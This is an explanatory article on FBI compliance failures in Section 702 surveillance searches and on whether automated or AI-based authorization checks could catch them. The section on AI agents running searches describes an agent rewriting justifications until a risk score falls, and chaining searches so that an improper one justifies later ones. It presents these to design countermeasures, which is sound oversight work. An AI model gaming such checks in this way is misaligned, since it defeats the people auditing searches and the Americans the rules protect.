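# What automated authorization checks on surveillance searches miss: the evidence from Section 702 compliance failures

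## Section 702 searches and the rules that govern them

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a 2008 United States law that let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. It required American communications companies to help. The law lapsed in June 2026, though collection under it continues for now. The agencies store what they collect and later search it by name, phone number or email address, and some of those searches look for Americans. From about 2016 to 2021, Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) employees broke the rules on such searches many thousands of times, and judges and auditors described the breaches in unusual detail.

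Their record can help test a proposed safeguard, the automated authorization check. This is software that compares a search with the legal rules and recorded approvals before the search runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The idea is most appealing where AI systems write or run the searches, because there may be no person reviewing each one. Whether such a check would work depends first on what the rules require.

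### How Americans' messages enter the data

A traditional FISA order covers one target. The government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978, probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead approves the whole program each year. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification and procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data. Once the court approves, the agencies choose the targets themselves for up to a year.

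The agency may target only foreigners whom it reasonably believes are outside the United States and expects to have intelligence on an approved subject. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), lists four approved subjects: counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community-written news summary.

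No agency may target a U.S. person, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. But when a target in Vienna emails a supplier in Ohio, the email company hands over the message, and the supplier's words go into the database with the target's. Officials call this incidental collection, meaning only that the American was not the target. Messages in which foreigners discuss an American enter the database the same way. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that three federal appeals courts have considered incidental collection and all held that it needs no warrant. The political fight therefore centers on whether and how agencies may search the stored data for an American.

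The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center receive the data in "unminimized" form, meaning before anyone has applied the procedures that protect Americans' information. All four may search what they hold. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation. Such targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025, or roughly ten thousand people.

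Although the FBI's share is small, it has caused the most trouble and is subject to the strictest rules. The bureau is both a police force and an intelligence agency, and until 2024 it alone could search the data for evidence of ordinary crime. The fullest account of how the FBI searches the data is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year to 20 April 2025, nearly all of them through one database, which the review calls System 1.

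### What counts as a query

The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored, unminimized Section 702 communications that involve or discuss U.S. persons. The definition covers the contents of a message as well as its noncontents, which are data about the message, such as who sent it to whom and when. The FBI's querying procedures, which the FISC reviews every year, define a query in almost the same words but without the limit to U.S. persons. They cover any "section 702-acquired information that is located in an FBI system", including metadata, so an FBI search for a foreigner's phone number is also a query.

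Both definitions depend on whether a term is used to retrieve data, not on whether a person types it into a search box. In March 2026 the FISC ruled on how this applies to filter tools inside the databases.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes a U.S. person query as one with terms "reasonably likely to identify a U.S. person", which can include a name, email address or phone number. The category depends on the search term, so a search for a foreign target's address is not a U.S. person query even if it returns many Americans' emails. Employees often do not know whether the person behind an address is American, so the procedures provide presumptions for those cases.

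### The query standard

With narrow exceptions, every FBI query, whether it concerns an American or a foreigner, must be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". One exception, added in September 2024, lets employees search for spam in order to mark it as junk. Foreign intelligence information is, broadly, information that relates to protecting the country from national security threats or to its foreign affairs. Information that concerns a U.S. person must be *necessary* to those ends, a higher bar. The procedures break the query standard into three parts: the employee must have an authorized purpose, namely to retrieve foreign intelligence; the employee must have a specific factual basis for expecting the query to do so; and the query term must fit that aim without pulling in unrelated information.

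In a hypothetical case, the FBI is investigating a foreign intelligence officer who is a Section 702 target. In one email, the officer tells a colleague that a consultant in Denver has promised him drawings of a radar component, and he gives the consultant's email address. An FBI agent searches for that address and uses limiters, settings that narrow a query further, to search only the officer's case file and only the past year. The search passes all three parts of the test because the agent wants to know what a foreign spy service is getting, has an email that points to the consultant, and used a term that belongs to one person.

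Small changes make it fail:

- The agent hears that the consultant cheats on his taxes and runs the same search solely to find proof. This fails on purpose. Since 2024 the law has barred FBI searches that seek only evidence of a crime, except to deal with threats to life or serious injury, or to meet duties in litigation.
- The agent gets the attendance list of a trade fair that the consultant visited and searches for all forty names, hoping to find other recruits. The purpose is genuine, but no fact connects any one of the forty to the foreign officer, so the search fails on justification. A reason that covers the list as a whole will not do, because each term needs its own.
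- The agent searches for the consultant's surname, Miller, in every case file and every year. Purpose and facts both hold up, but the query would return the messages of every Miller in the database. It fails on design.

The tax search and the lawful search are letter for letter the same. Only the agent's reason differs.

A query can also break the rules by mistake. If the agent mistypes the consultant's address, the query fails the justification requirement because the agent has no facts about the owner of the address entered. The FBI and its overseers have disagreed for years about how much factual basis a query needs.

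### What an FBI employee must do before searching for an American

The current steps come from FBI policies of 2021 to 2024 and from the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024, which wrote most of those policies into law and added to them. Before running a U.S. person query, an employee has to:

- Choose to include Section 702 data. Until 2021 the systems searched it by default, and some employees queried it without knowing.
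- Label the term as identifying a U.S. person, a presumed U.S. person or neither. The further requirements hang on this label.
- Write down the specific facts that make the query likely to return foreign intelligence. Until September 2023 an employee could run the query first and write the explanation before opening the results.
- Get an FBI attorney's approval on a separate form, then enter the attorney's name and the date in the system. An approval lasts at most 180 days.
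- Say whether the term falls into a sensitive category and, if it does, get the higher approval that the category calls for.

The FBI's Deputy Director must personally approve a query that uses a term identifying an elected official, an appointee of the president or a governor, a political candidate, a political organization or a prominent member of one, or a news organization or one of its members. FBI policy also requires a senior attorney's approval. An attorney's approval is enough for queries that identify religious organizations or their prominent members, and for batch jobs, in which a single action runs many queries on one justification. RISAA bars political appointees from taking part in approving sensitive queries and batch jobs. If FBI employees search for a member of Congress by name, the bureau must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership, unless the FBI Director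 finds that doing so would impede an investigation.

In an emergency that threatens life or serious injury, the employee can search without advance approval but must still put the facts in writing. Official accounts differ on who may approve an ordinary U.S. person query. *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), a government fact sheet, describes attorney approval as a statutory requirement. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the statute allows either a supervisor or an attorney to approve, and the FBI chose to allow only attorneys. On that reading, FBI leaders could loosen the rule without asking Congress.

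System 1 already does some of what an automated check would do. It blocks a query if the user selects evidence of a crime as the only purpose, and it does not proceed with a U.S. person query until the user fills in the approval fields. But the user supplies the purpose, the label, and the approver's name and date.

The FBI's count of U.S. person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the fall came before RISAA became law, so the statute cannot explain all of it. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the decline as a sign that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but they also relay the government's worry that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment discourage employees from running searches they should run. The number of sensitive queries rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

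### Who oversees the searches

- The FISC reviews the querying procedures, and how well the FBI has followed them, before it approves another year of the program.
- The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) audits FBI queries and must report every violation it finds, known as a compliance incident, to the FISC.
- The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which dates from 2020, checks queries against the law and against the bureau's own policies.
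- The DOJ inspector general examines the system as a whole, and relied on NSD's legal judgments about individual queries for the 2025 review.
- Congress receives reports of violations and decides whether the law continues.

RISAA ordered the Justice Department to audit every query the FBI labeled as a U.S. person query within 180 days of the query. The requirement was set to expire no later than 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal auditors, who took on the same full review, have had more than a dozen vacancies at a time. In March 2025, the bureau told them that their office would lose its separate standing and move into the Inspection Division.

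### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. RISAA renewed it for two years, and a later act set the deadline at 12 June 2026. A last-minute extension failed in the House of Representatives on 11 June, as ABC News reported in *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because a transition rule keeps any order the FISC had already issued under it in force until that order expires (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved the program for one year in March 2026, although the court had not published that order by late June. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the approval ends on 17 March 2027. Until then, the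 old law still governs activity under the order and the FISC keeps its oversight, so the FBI must still follow the query standard and the approval rules. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each new target.

Congress had not restored Section 702 by 4 December 2026. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wants to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it renewed by then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, opposes renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s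 Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. More than 25 civil society groups object to using the defense bill and want the government to obtain a court order before it searches for Americans' private communications. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

One Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant for searches that use U.S. person terms. If it became law, an FBI attorney's approval would no longer be enough, and an automated check would have to look for a judge's order.

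## What an automated check reads and decides

An authorization check can use only information that exists before a search runs. For an FBI search of Section 702 data, that information consists of seven items. The bureau's main search database, System 1, already collects most of them.

| Input | Where it comes from now |
|---|---|
| User | The account that runs the search |
| Search term and limiters | The user enters them |
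| Data source | The user opts in to Section 702 data |
| U.S. person label | The user chooses it |
| Stated purpose | The user selects it on screen |
| Written facts | The user writes them, but only for U.S. person queries |
| Approval record | An attorney approves a form outside the system, and the user enters the attorney's name and the date |

Only the approval involves a second person. The user uploads the approval form to Sentinel, the FBI's case management system, and System 1 does not store it. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that building the forms into the search system would improve compliance, but System 1 is too old to support this.

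The check can allow a search, block it, or hold it until a person, usually an FBI attorney, decides. Some searches need a person's decision because the rules have exceptions. For instance, the ban on searches that seek only evidence of a crime exempts those needed for litigation. The FBI ran 1,081 crime-only searches with U.S. person terms in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

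The FBI's handling of these searches is a good model for a referral. When System 1 blocks one, the user sees a message to consult an attorney or exclude Section 702 data. If the attorney agrees that an exception applies, the user still cannot run the search, so technical support staff run it and pass on the results.

A referral also lets a person ask questions that the legal test leaves out. Paul Abbate, the FBI's Deputy Director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that for each sensitive query he asked whether the bureau could get the information in a less intrusive way. He sent some requests back for narrowing and refused several, in some cases because of "optics". The FBI tracks only the requests it approves, so nobody can study those refusals. An automated check could easily improve on this by logging every block and referral.

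### The decision, step by step

The rule below takes the tests that need no judgment first and stops as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. If the search does not reach Section 702 data, let it run. Other rules may apply, but these do not.
2. If the user's access has lapsed, for instance because the user missed the annual training, block the search.
3. If the stated purpose is one that the law forbids, block the search and send the user to an attorney, who can decide whether an exception applies.
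4. Compare the label with the term. If the user labeled the term as foreign and it looks American, refer the search.
5. If the term identifies a U.S. person or a presumed one, find the approval. Block the search unless the approval covers this term with these limiters, comes from someone entitled to give it, and is no more than 180 days old.
6. If the term falls into a sensitive category, require the higher approval as well.
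7. Read the written facts against the query standard. If they clearly meet it, allow the search. If not, refer it.

A search in response to a threat to life needs a separate path, which skips the approval in step 5 and alerts an auditor immediately. The FBI's procedures define the emergency exception more broadly for sensitive queries, where it also covers cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure. Software that used one definition for all queries would get some cases wrong.

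A search for the Denver consultant passes all seven steps if the agent has the foreign officer's email, an attorney's approval for the consultant's email address, and the right limiters. If the agent searches for the surname Miller instead, step 5 stops the search because the attorney approved only the email address. A search for the forty names from the trade fair reaches step 7 only if an attorney has approved all forty, and step 7 then has to detect that attending a fair does not connect anyone to the officer. The search for tax evidence passes every step if the agent selects foreign intelligence as the purpose and copies the facts from the lawful search. Its inputs are then identical to those of the lawful search, so no rule applied to them can tell the two searches apart.

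Someone also has to decide what the law means before a programmer can write step 3. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that RISAA's ban on crime-only searches is ambiguous and may cover all of them or only those that use U.S. person terms. The FBI's procedures follow the stricter reading. A programmer working from the statute alone could have chosen the other one, and only someone who read the code would see that choice.

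The rules also change. From 2022 the FBI required an attorney's approval for searches about people with ties to American universities, but dropped that category after RISAA omitted it. The exception for spam searches took effect in September 2024. A check therefore needs rules with effective dates, so that an auditor can see which ones applied on the day of the search.

The seven steps use three kinds of test. Steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 require looking something up in a record, which software does very reliably. Step 4 requires recognizing a type of identifier, which software can often do. Step 7 requires judging whether the facts in a piece of writing meet a legal standard, and the argument about AI begins with this step.

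### Looking up a record

Agrawal, Kiernan, Srikant and colleagues (2002) proposed this kind of test in *Hippocratic Databases*, with companies that held customer data in mind. A database would store the purposes for which it holds each kind of data and the users who may use the data for each purpose. Every query would include a purpose, and the database would run the query only if the purpose and the user both matched the stored rules.

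*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) developed the idea into a formal model. Purposes form a tree, so permission for a general purpose such as marketing also covers the narrower ones beneath it. The data's owner can attach permitted and prohibited purposes to a whole table, a column or a single entry, and a prohibition overrides a permission. For example, a shop might let its staff use a customer's phone number for deliveries but prohibit its use for marketing.

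The harder problem was determining the purpose of a query. Byun and colleagues considered having the user state it, giving each application a fixed purpose, or having the system infer it from context. They chose the first, and the system then verified that the user's role allowed the stated purpose. This stops a marketing clerk from claiming to be in the delivery department, but it doesn't stop a delivery clerk from looking up an ex-wife's address and giving the purpose as delivery.

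System 1's block on crime-only searches is a small version of the same design, with the same weakness. The FBI has the records for a much fuller one, as its internal auditors' own checklist suggests. For every U.S. person query, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, they ask nine things:

- whether the user did anything further with the results, such as sorting or searching within them;
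- whether the user had the approval that a U.S. person query needs;
- whether a sensitive query had its higher approval;
- whether the approver had the authority to approve;
- whether the search terms matched the approved ones;
- whether the user applied the approved limiters;
- whether the query met the purpose, design and justification parts of the query standard;
- whether the label was right;
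- whether the user uploaded the approval form to Sentinel.

Seven of the nine questions concern recorded facts. Two of those, on the further use of the results and the upload, concern events that normally happen after the search. Software could answer the other five before the search runs if it could read the approval form. It would catch a mistyped address by comparing the term character by character. It could also tell whether the form named the right attorney, since an agent in a field office must go to that office's own counsel and headquarters staff to a national security attorney at headquarters.

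When the auditors find a possible problem, they email the user and copy an attorney, and they try to finish each review within a week of getting the data. Automating the five lookups would mostly move existing work from after the search to before it. This would matter a good deal to a person whose messages the FBI would otherwise have read before the review.

### Recognizing an identifier

The FBI has built software that attempts the other two kinds of test. Its internal auditors worked with a private contractor to develop the Query Assistant, a training tool for use before a search. The user fills in fields for the query's design, label, purpose and justification. The tool rates the draft query as low, medium or high risk, explains why it may or may not comply, and links to the relevant law, guidance and training.

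The Query Assistant checks the label by looking for terms whose form indicates a country. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, these include American phone numbers, street addresses, Social Security numbers, passport numbers and internet addresses located in the United States. The tool also recognizes some terms as probably foreign. If the label doesn't match the term, the tool asks the user to confirm the label.

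Most of this is pattern matching, which takes little enough computation to run on every search. But many search terms have no revealing pattern. A personal name or a webmail address, for example, does not indicate a country. Recognizing a journalist or a candidate for office requires an up-to-date list of such people, and RISAA's category of people "prominent" in a political organization would be hard to turn into a list.

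The two possible labeling errors also have different consequences. A foreigner labeled as American gets extra protection and the FBI spends some extra time on paperwork, whereas an American labeled as foreign (an "undermark", in the auditors' term) loses the attorney's approval and the guaranteed audit. Step 4 therefore refers only searches in which a term that appears to be American is labeled foreign.

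### Judging the written facts

The query standard requires a specific factual basis. In practice, the reader of a justification has to find a link from the search term to a person and another from that person to a foreign power. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found 18 U.S. person queries in the year after RISAA that the Justice Department's NSD judged to lack sufficient facts. Most were missing one of the two links. In the Denver case, the officer's email contains both links.

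People find it hard to judge consistently whether a search meets the query standard. The FBI's auditors come from accounting, finance and information technology as well as auditing. They ran two studies of FBI searches before RISAA, one of 2,159 queries and one of 558, and NSD staff thought they applied the standard better in the second. NSD still says they lack the expertise to decide alone which queries the government must report to the FISC. Trained auditors needed years of practice and the support of NSD's lawyers, so a model's judgments should get the same kind of testing before anyone relies on them.

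The Query Assistant compares a draft with past violations, using a repository of the notices that the Justice Department has filed with the FISC. This works well for familiar mistakes, but not for a new kind of mistake or a false statement that reads like a good justification, because neither resembles anything in the repository. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help users write their justifications, which is different from judging them.

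FBI employees had doubts about the tool before they used it. One witness questioned whether the risk scores were accurate and whether users would rely on them too heavily. An agent might, for example, drop a lawful search because the tool rated it high risk, when writing a better justification or consulting an attorney would have solved the problem. Several others feared that requiring the tool would discourage searching in general.

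The auditors planned to launch the Query Assistant in August 2025. The inspector general's review, published that October, still described the launch as planned, and it is unclear whether agents ever got to use the tool. The contractor's agreement was due to end in 2026, and contractors then made up half of the small team that audits national security searches.

A language model could attempt the judgment more directly by reading the justification, looking for the two links and explaining what is missing. How far to trust it depends on the share of bad searches it catches, the share of good ones it wrongly stops, and how common bad searches are.

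Suppose a model flags 95 percent of improper searches and wrongly flags 5 percent of proper ones. In 2021, about 9.4 percent of the FBI queries that NSD reviewed failed the query standard. In 10,000 such queries, the model would flag about 893 improper ones and 453 proper ones, so about two flags in three would be correct. In the year after RISAA, 18 of 9,089 U.S. person queries lacked sufficient facts. At that rate, 10,000 queries would include about 20 improper ones, and the model would flag 19 of them along with roughly 500 proper ones. An attorney who received those referrals would find a real problem in about one of every 27 and would reasonably start approving them without close review.

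The comparison is a little biased against the model, because the 2021 figure counts every way of failing the query standard, while the later one counts only missing facts. The later queries had also already passed attorney review. Still, the comparison suggests that a model judge would add little after a careful attorney's review and much more where nobody reviews the search.

At present, searches with terms labeled as foreign need no attorney's approval and no written facts, and NSD audits only samples of them. A model would have nothing to read for these searches unless the FBI began to require a written reason. At least one mid-sized field office has required both a written reason and attorney approval since June 2023, and its staff told the inspector general that the burden was reasonable. Witnesses elsewhere expected a heavy burden for employees who run dozens or hundreds of searches.

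The government is better placed than any outside researcher to measure a model's accuracy on this task because it holds thousands of written justifications, each with a verdict from a Justice Department lawyer. But recent violations are too few for a precise estimate. If a model caught 17 of the 18 searches that lacked supporting facts, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. Older records contain far more failures, but agents wrote them under looser rules, and before late 2021 many agents chose a reason from a menu instead of writing one.

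### Before the search or soon after it

Official proposals for automation have mostly concerned audits, which review a search after it has run. In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the FBI explore "secure automated review and machine learning" to supplement its manual audits. Congress took up part of the idea in RISAA, which ordered the Director of National Intelligence to study technology that would let the FBI monitor compliance in near real time, including the cost of each option and whether the bureau could have it running within a year.

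The study went to Congress in July 2025. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, it found that the FBI lacked the resources to put such technology in place within a year. Witnesses had told the inspector general that System 1 was "antiquated" and "brittle." The FBI plans to retire it but has set no firm date, and the Query Assistant's developers designed their tool to work with any successor.

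As a partial substitute, the bureau has a dashboard called Query Navigator, which its auditors deployed shortly after RISAA became law. It gives senior managers and FBI attorneys nearly current data on the searches that employees have run. The dashboard doesn't block searches, but a monitor that runs after a search can use information that isn't available beforehand, including what the search returned and what the user did next. For example, it could detect that a user gave a counterintelligence reason and then opened only messages about someone's divorce.

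### When an AI system writes the searches

Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using large language models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. *Security Without a Blank Check* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a policy group's article on the lapse of Section 702, urges Congress to act before AI outpaces the law. The main problems for an authorization check are the volume of searches, the way one search leads to another, and the source of the written reasons.

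The current safeguards depend on searches arriving at a pace people can review. The FBI ran 7,413 U.S. person queries in 2025, about 20 a day, which is few enough for an attorney to approve each one beforehand and for two sets of auditors to read it afterwards. Automated tools have exceeded that pace before. The FBI counted almost 3.2 million U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board traces nearly all of them to several large batch jobs that one employee ran to look for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. An AI agent can also draw up its own list of search terms, which a person has to do for a batch job.

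Suppose an agent starts with fifty phone numbers from a terrorist suspect's phone, the sort of list FBI analysts search in batch jobs. Each search turns up five new correspondents. The agent searches for all of them, then for the new correspondents those searches turn up, for a total of 1,550 searches. If all the people were Americans, the searches from that single lead would equal a fifth of the bureau's U.S. person queries for 2025. An attorney who spent ten minutes reviewing each search would need more than six working weeks.

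The agent could not have asked for those approvals at the start, because it learned most of the names only by reading earlier results. The FBI could make the agent stop at every new American, which would preserve the rule but lose most of the speed. It could instead let attorneys approve a method of searching in advance, such as "all correspondents of this target within two steps", but that would fit badly with the query standard, which requires facts to support each term.

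Chained searches also create a problem that checking each search separately cannot detect. The facts that justify the tenth search may come from the results of the ninth. If the agent should never have run the ninth, the tenth can still have a specific, accurate and relevant justification, and step 7 will pass it. To catch this, the check has to record where each fact came from and trace it back to its origin. An auditor would need the same record, since a sample of individual searches would show only searches that look justified on their own.

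Model-written reasons also weaken the test. Writing a justification gives auditors something to read, and it makes a human agent think before searching, which NSD credits with part of the fall in violations. In 2019, the FBI's first version of this requirement let users pick a ready-made justification from a list. The FISC doubted that this achieved much, and the bureau switched to free text in 2021. A language model writes free text as easily as a person picks from a list, so a fluent justification from a model is not evidence that anyone weighed the search.

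Instant feedback makes this worse. The Query Assistant tells a user why a draft looks risky, which helps a new agent learn the rules. An AI agent with the same feedback could rewrite its justification repeatedly until the score fell, without learning anything new about the person it wanted to search for. A check on AI agents' searches should therefore keep every draft, limit the number of attempts, and send a search to a person when the wording has changed but the evidence has not. The justification should also cite the source document for each fact so that the check can open it. The same model should not both write and judge the justification, because if it misread a fact while writing, it would probably misread it again while judging.

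The check should also require the user field to name an employee who answers for each AI agent's searches, and should block any agent that lacks one. The FBI immediately suspends access to raw surveillance data for any employee involved in a violation, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. Fear of such penalties makes people careful, and some FBI staff think perhaps too careful. Suspending an agent's account would stop its searches, but it would not make the next agent more cautious unless someone also changed the model or its instructions.

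AI would make it easier to require written reasons for searches labeled as foreign. The usual objection is the burden on employees, which would not apply to an AI agent. The FBI could require a sourced justification for every search an AI agent runs, whatever the label, which would give auditors a record they now lack for most searches. It could also test the agent before giving it access to real data. Almost every witness whom the DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed wanted a practice environment where employees could write searches without risking a violation. In the same environment, the FBI could run an AI agent through several thousand invented cases and have NSD lawyers mark the results to find out how often it breaks the rules. The FBI could use that rate to judge whether a model checking the agent's searches would mostly catch violations, as in the 2021 example, or mostly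 interfere with legitimate searches.

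## What the record of violations contains

Real violations are the best test cases for an authorization check. The fullest list is in the joint assessments that NSD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) send to the FISC and Congress every six months. The government later publishes redacted copies. The assessments sort violations by the rule broken, and most of the categories do not involve searches.

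### From collection to search

NSA starts collection by "tasking" an email account or phone number, which means having a communications company hand over its traffic, and ends collection by "detasking" it. The examples here come from ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025), which covers December 2021 to May 2022.

- A tasking error is a mistake in starting collection, such as choosing an account that NSA should have known an American used. In one case another agency asked NSA to task an account, then withdrew the request while it was pending. NSA could not detask an account that it had not yet tasked, so the withdrawal had no effect and collection began.
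- A detasking error is a failure to stop in time, for instance after a target enters the United States. One analyst found messages suggesting that a target might be an American and asked the Department of Homeland Security about it. No answer came, and the analyst did not stop the collection that day.
- Overcollection happens when the systems that collect from a properly tasked account also pick up data from accounts that nobody tasked. A fault that delivered a stranger's mailbox along with the target's would count. The government reported no such incidents at NSA between December 2020 and May 2022.
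- In a documentation error, NSA had good grounds to collect, but the analyst failed to record them properly. Reviewers later moved some of these cases to the tasking category, because NSA had no good reason to expect foreign intelligence from the accounts at all.
- A notification delay means that NSA took too long to tell NSD and ODNI that an American, or someone inside the United States, was using a tasked account. In some cases NSA had conflicting signs of where the target was, could not resolve them, and reported late.
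- A minimization error breaks the rules on keeping, using or sharing what NSA has collected. NSA's translation software, for example, saved fragments of text that it had failed to translate in error logs. The logs did not record which legal authority the text came from, and no deletion routine covered them.
- A query error is an improper search. One NSA analyst searched for a corporate email account that a legitimate foreign target used. The company was American, so the address needed a lawyer's approval, which the analyst did not have.

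Query errors made up 26.4 percent of NSA's violations in those six months. Documentation errors made up 26.3 percent, tasking errors 23.8, notification delays 10.3, detasking errors 7.1 and minimization errors 1.8, and other violations made up the rest. A perfect check on NSA's queries would therefore have missed nearly three-quarters of its violations.

The FBI's targeting errors stayed in single digits in most six-month periods, but the Justice Department's National Security Division reported 16,036 FBI query violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in the six months from December 2021 through May 2022.

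### Outside the reach of a query check

The seven inputs to the check describe a search and the person who runs it, but not how a message got into the database. Suppose the foreign intelligence officer in the Denver example is a permanent resident of the United States. NSA should not have tasked his account and has to delete what it collected. But until someone discovers his status, an FBI agent can search for the Denver consultant with a proper purpose, specific facts and an attorney's approval, and get messages that the government had no right to hold.

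A database could usefully hide an account's messages as soon as someone questioned the targeting, but a person or another system would have to find the mistake first.

Data that an agency keeps too long can escape the check more completely. The translation logs were outside the collection that analysts search, and only NSA's developers and administrators could open them. No query was involved, so a query check would have had nothing to examine. NSA also found data that had reached its systems after the agency finished deleting everything from the same source.

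Improper sharing usually happens after the search. Some NSA offices used a software tool incorrectly when they redacted Americans' names in reports, so recipients could remove the redactions and read the names. The search behind such a report could have been lawful.

Agencies do automate safeguards at these other points, but those safeguards also fail. NSA has systems that alert analysts when an account needs detasking. In one incident, a communications company changed the format of its warnings, NSA's systems could no longer process them, and the analysts did not know they were missing any. An authorization check that depends on outside records could also fail unnoticed, for example if a change in a form's layout made approvals unreadable.

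### How the targeting rate works

Officials often cite the low number of targeting mistakes as evidence that the program follows the law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that targeting compliance was at least 99.82 percent at NSA and at least 99.96 percent at the FBI in every six-month period from June 2021 to November 2024.

For NSA, the calculation divides the number of targeting incidents in six months by the average number of accounts under collection on a given day, then subtracts the result from 100 percent. The incidents include tasking and detasking errors, documentation errors, notification delays and any overcollection. The number of accounts is classified. If it were 350,000, about one for each target in 2025, the worst NSA rate in the series would mean roughly 630 incidents in six months.

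ODNI calculates the FBI's rate differently. The bureau applies its own targeting rules when NSA asks it to obtain communications from certain accounts, and ODNI divides the FBI's errors by the number of accounts the bureau approved. NSD and ODNI review only the approvals for which the FBI's own database checks returned information, plus, in the first half of 2022, a sample of the rest.

Both rates include only errors that someone found and reported, and a missing note counts the same as a wrongly targeted American. ODNI also publishes narrower figures for NSA. In the six months to May 2022, tasking errors that affected U.S. persons came to 0.004 percent of accounts, and late detaskings to 0.002 percent. These figures are better evidence that NSA rarely targets Americans by mistake.

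One office's misunderstanding can still raise the overall incident rate. In the six months to May 2018 the rate reached 1 percent, mainly because one NSA office misunderstood a targeting tool. It rose again in late 2022, to 0.17 percent, after another office misread part of the procedures, according to ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025).

The targeting record doesn't show whether the agencies searched the data properly. The FBI followed the targeting rules almost perfectly in the same years that it broke the query rules tens of thousands of times.

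### Improper FBI queries by period

Problems with FBI searches were public well before 2021. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), recounts that in 2018 the FISC reported thousands of improper queries, including batch queries of more than 70,000 people. The joint assessments give more regular totals from December 2019. Each row covers the violations that NSD reported to the court in that period, regardless of when the searches took place.

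| Reported to the FISC | Queries reviewed | Violations | Failed the query standard | Only mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 – May 2020 | 187,501 | 1,536 | 1,188 | not counted |
| Jun – Nov 2020 | 56,576 | 1,266 | 864 | not counted |
| Dec 2020 – May 2021 | 58,906 | 207 | 111 | 16 |
| Jun – Nov 2021 | 2,519,931 | 81,289 | 23,488 | 57,565 |
| Dec 2021 – May 2022 | 13,223 | 994 | 290 | 702 |
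| Jun – Nov 2022 | 50,018 | 2,389 | 521 | 1,867 |

The row for December 2021 to May 2022 leaves out more than 15,000 violations that NSD found while following up an FBI internal audit. Including them gives the total of 16,036 mentioned earlier.

The best-known figure, larger than any in the table, is more than 278,000 noncompliant FBI queries of "raw FISA-acquired information". Judge Rudolph Contreras described these queries in a FISC opinion dated 21 April 2022, which the government released on 19 May 2023, as *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) recounts. The figure comes from the same internal audit, which examined searches from 1 April 2020 to 31 March 2021. The searches concerned, among others, people at the 2020 racial justice protests and donors to a congressional candidate. The Brennan Center quotes a 2023 finding by the Privacy and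 Civil Liberties Oversight Board that there were "tens of thousands" of improper queries about civil unrest alone between November 2020 and December 2021.

The court's figure of 278,000 refers to queries of raw FISA data, a category wider than Section 702 data because it also includes what the government collects under individual court orders. That wider scope probably explains part of the gap between 278,000 and the roughly 97,000 Section 702 query violations that NSD reported from June 2021 to May 2022. Fox News reported the 278,000 as searches for U.S. citizens in the year ending November 2021, which the court's wording does not support because it refers to queries, not citizens.

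The government stressed in ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), the notice accompanying the opinion, that all the violations came before the FBI began its reforms in summer 2021. Later figures are much better. DOJ reported in *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* that about 98 percent of the FBI searches it reviewed from 2023 were fully compliant. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) gives a rate of 98.6 percent for searches about Americans after RISAA.

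### Why the counts differ

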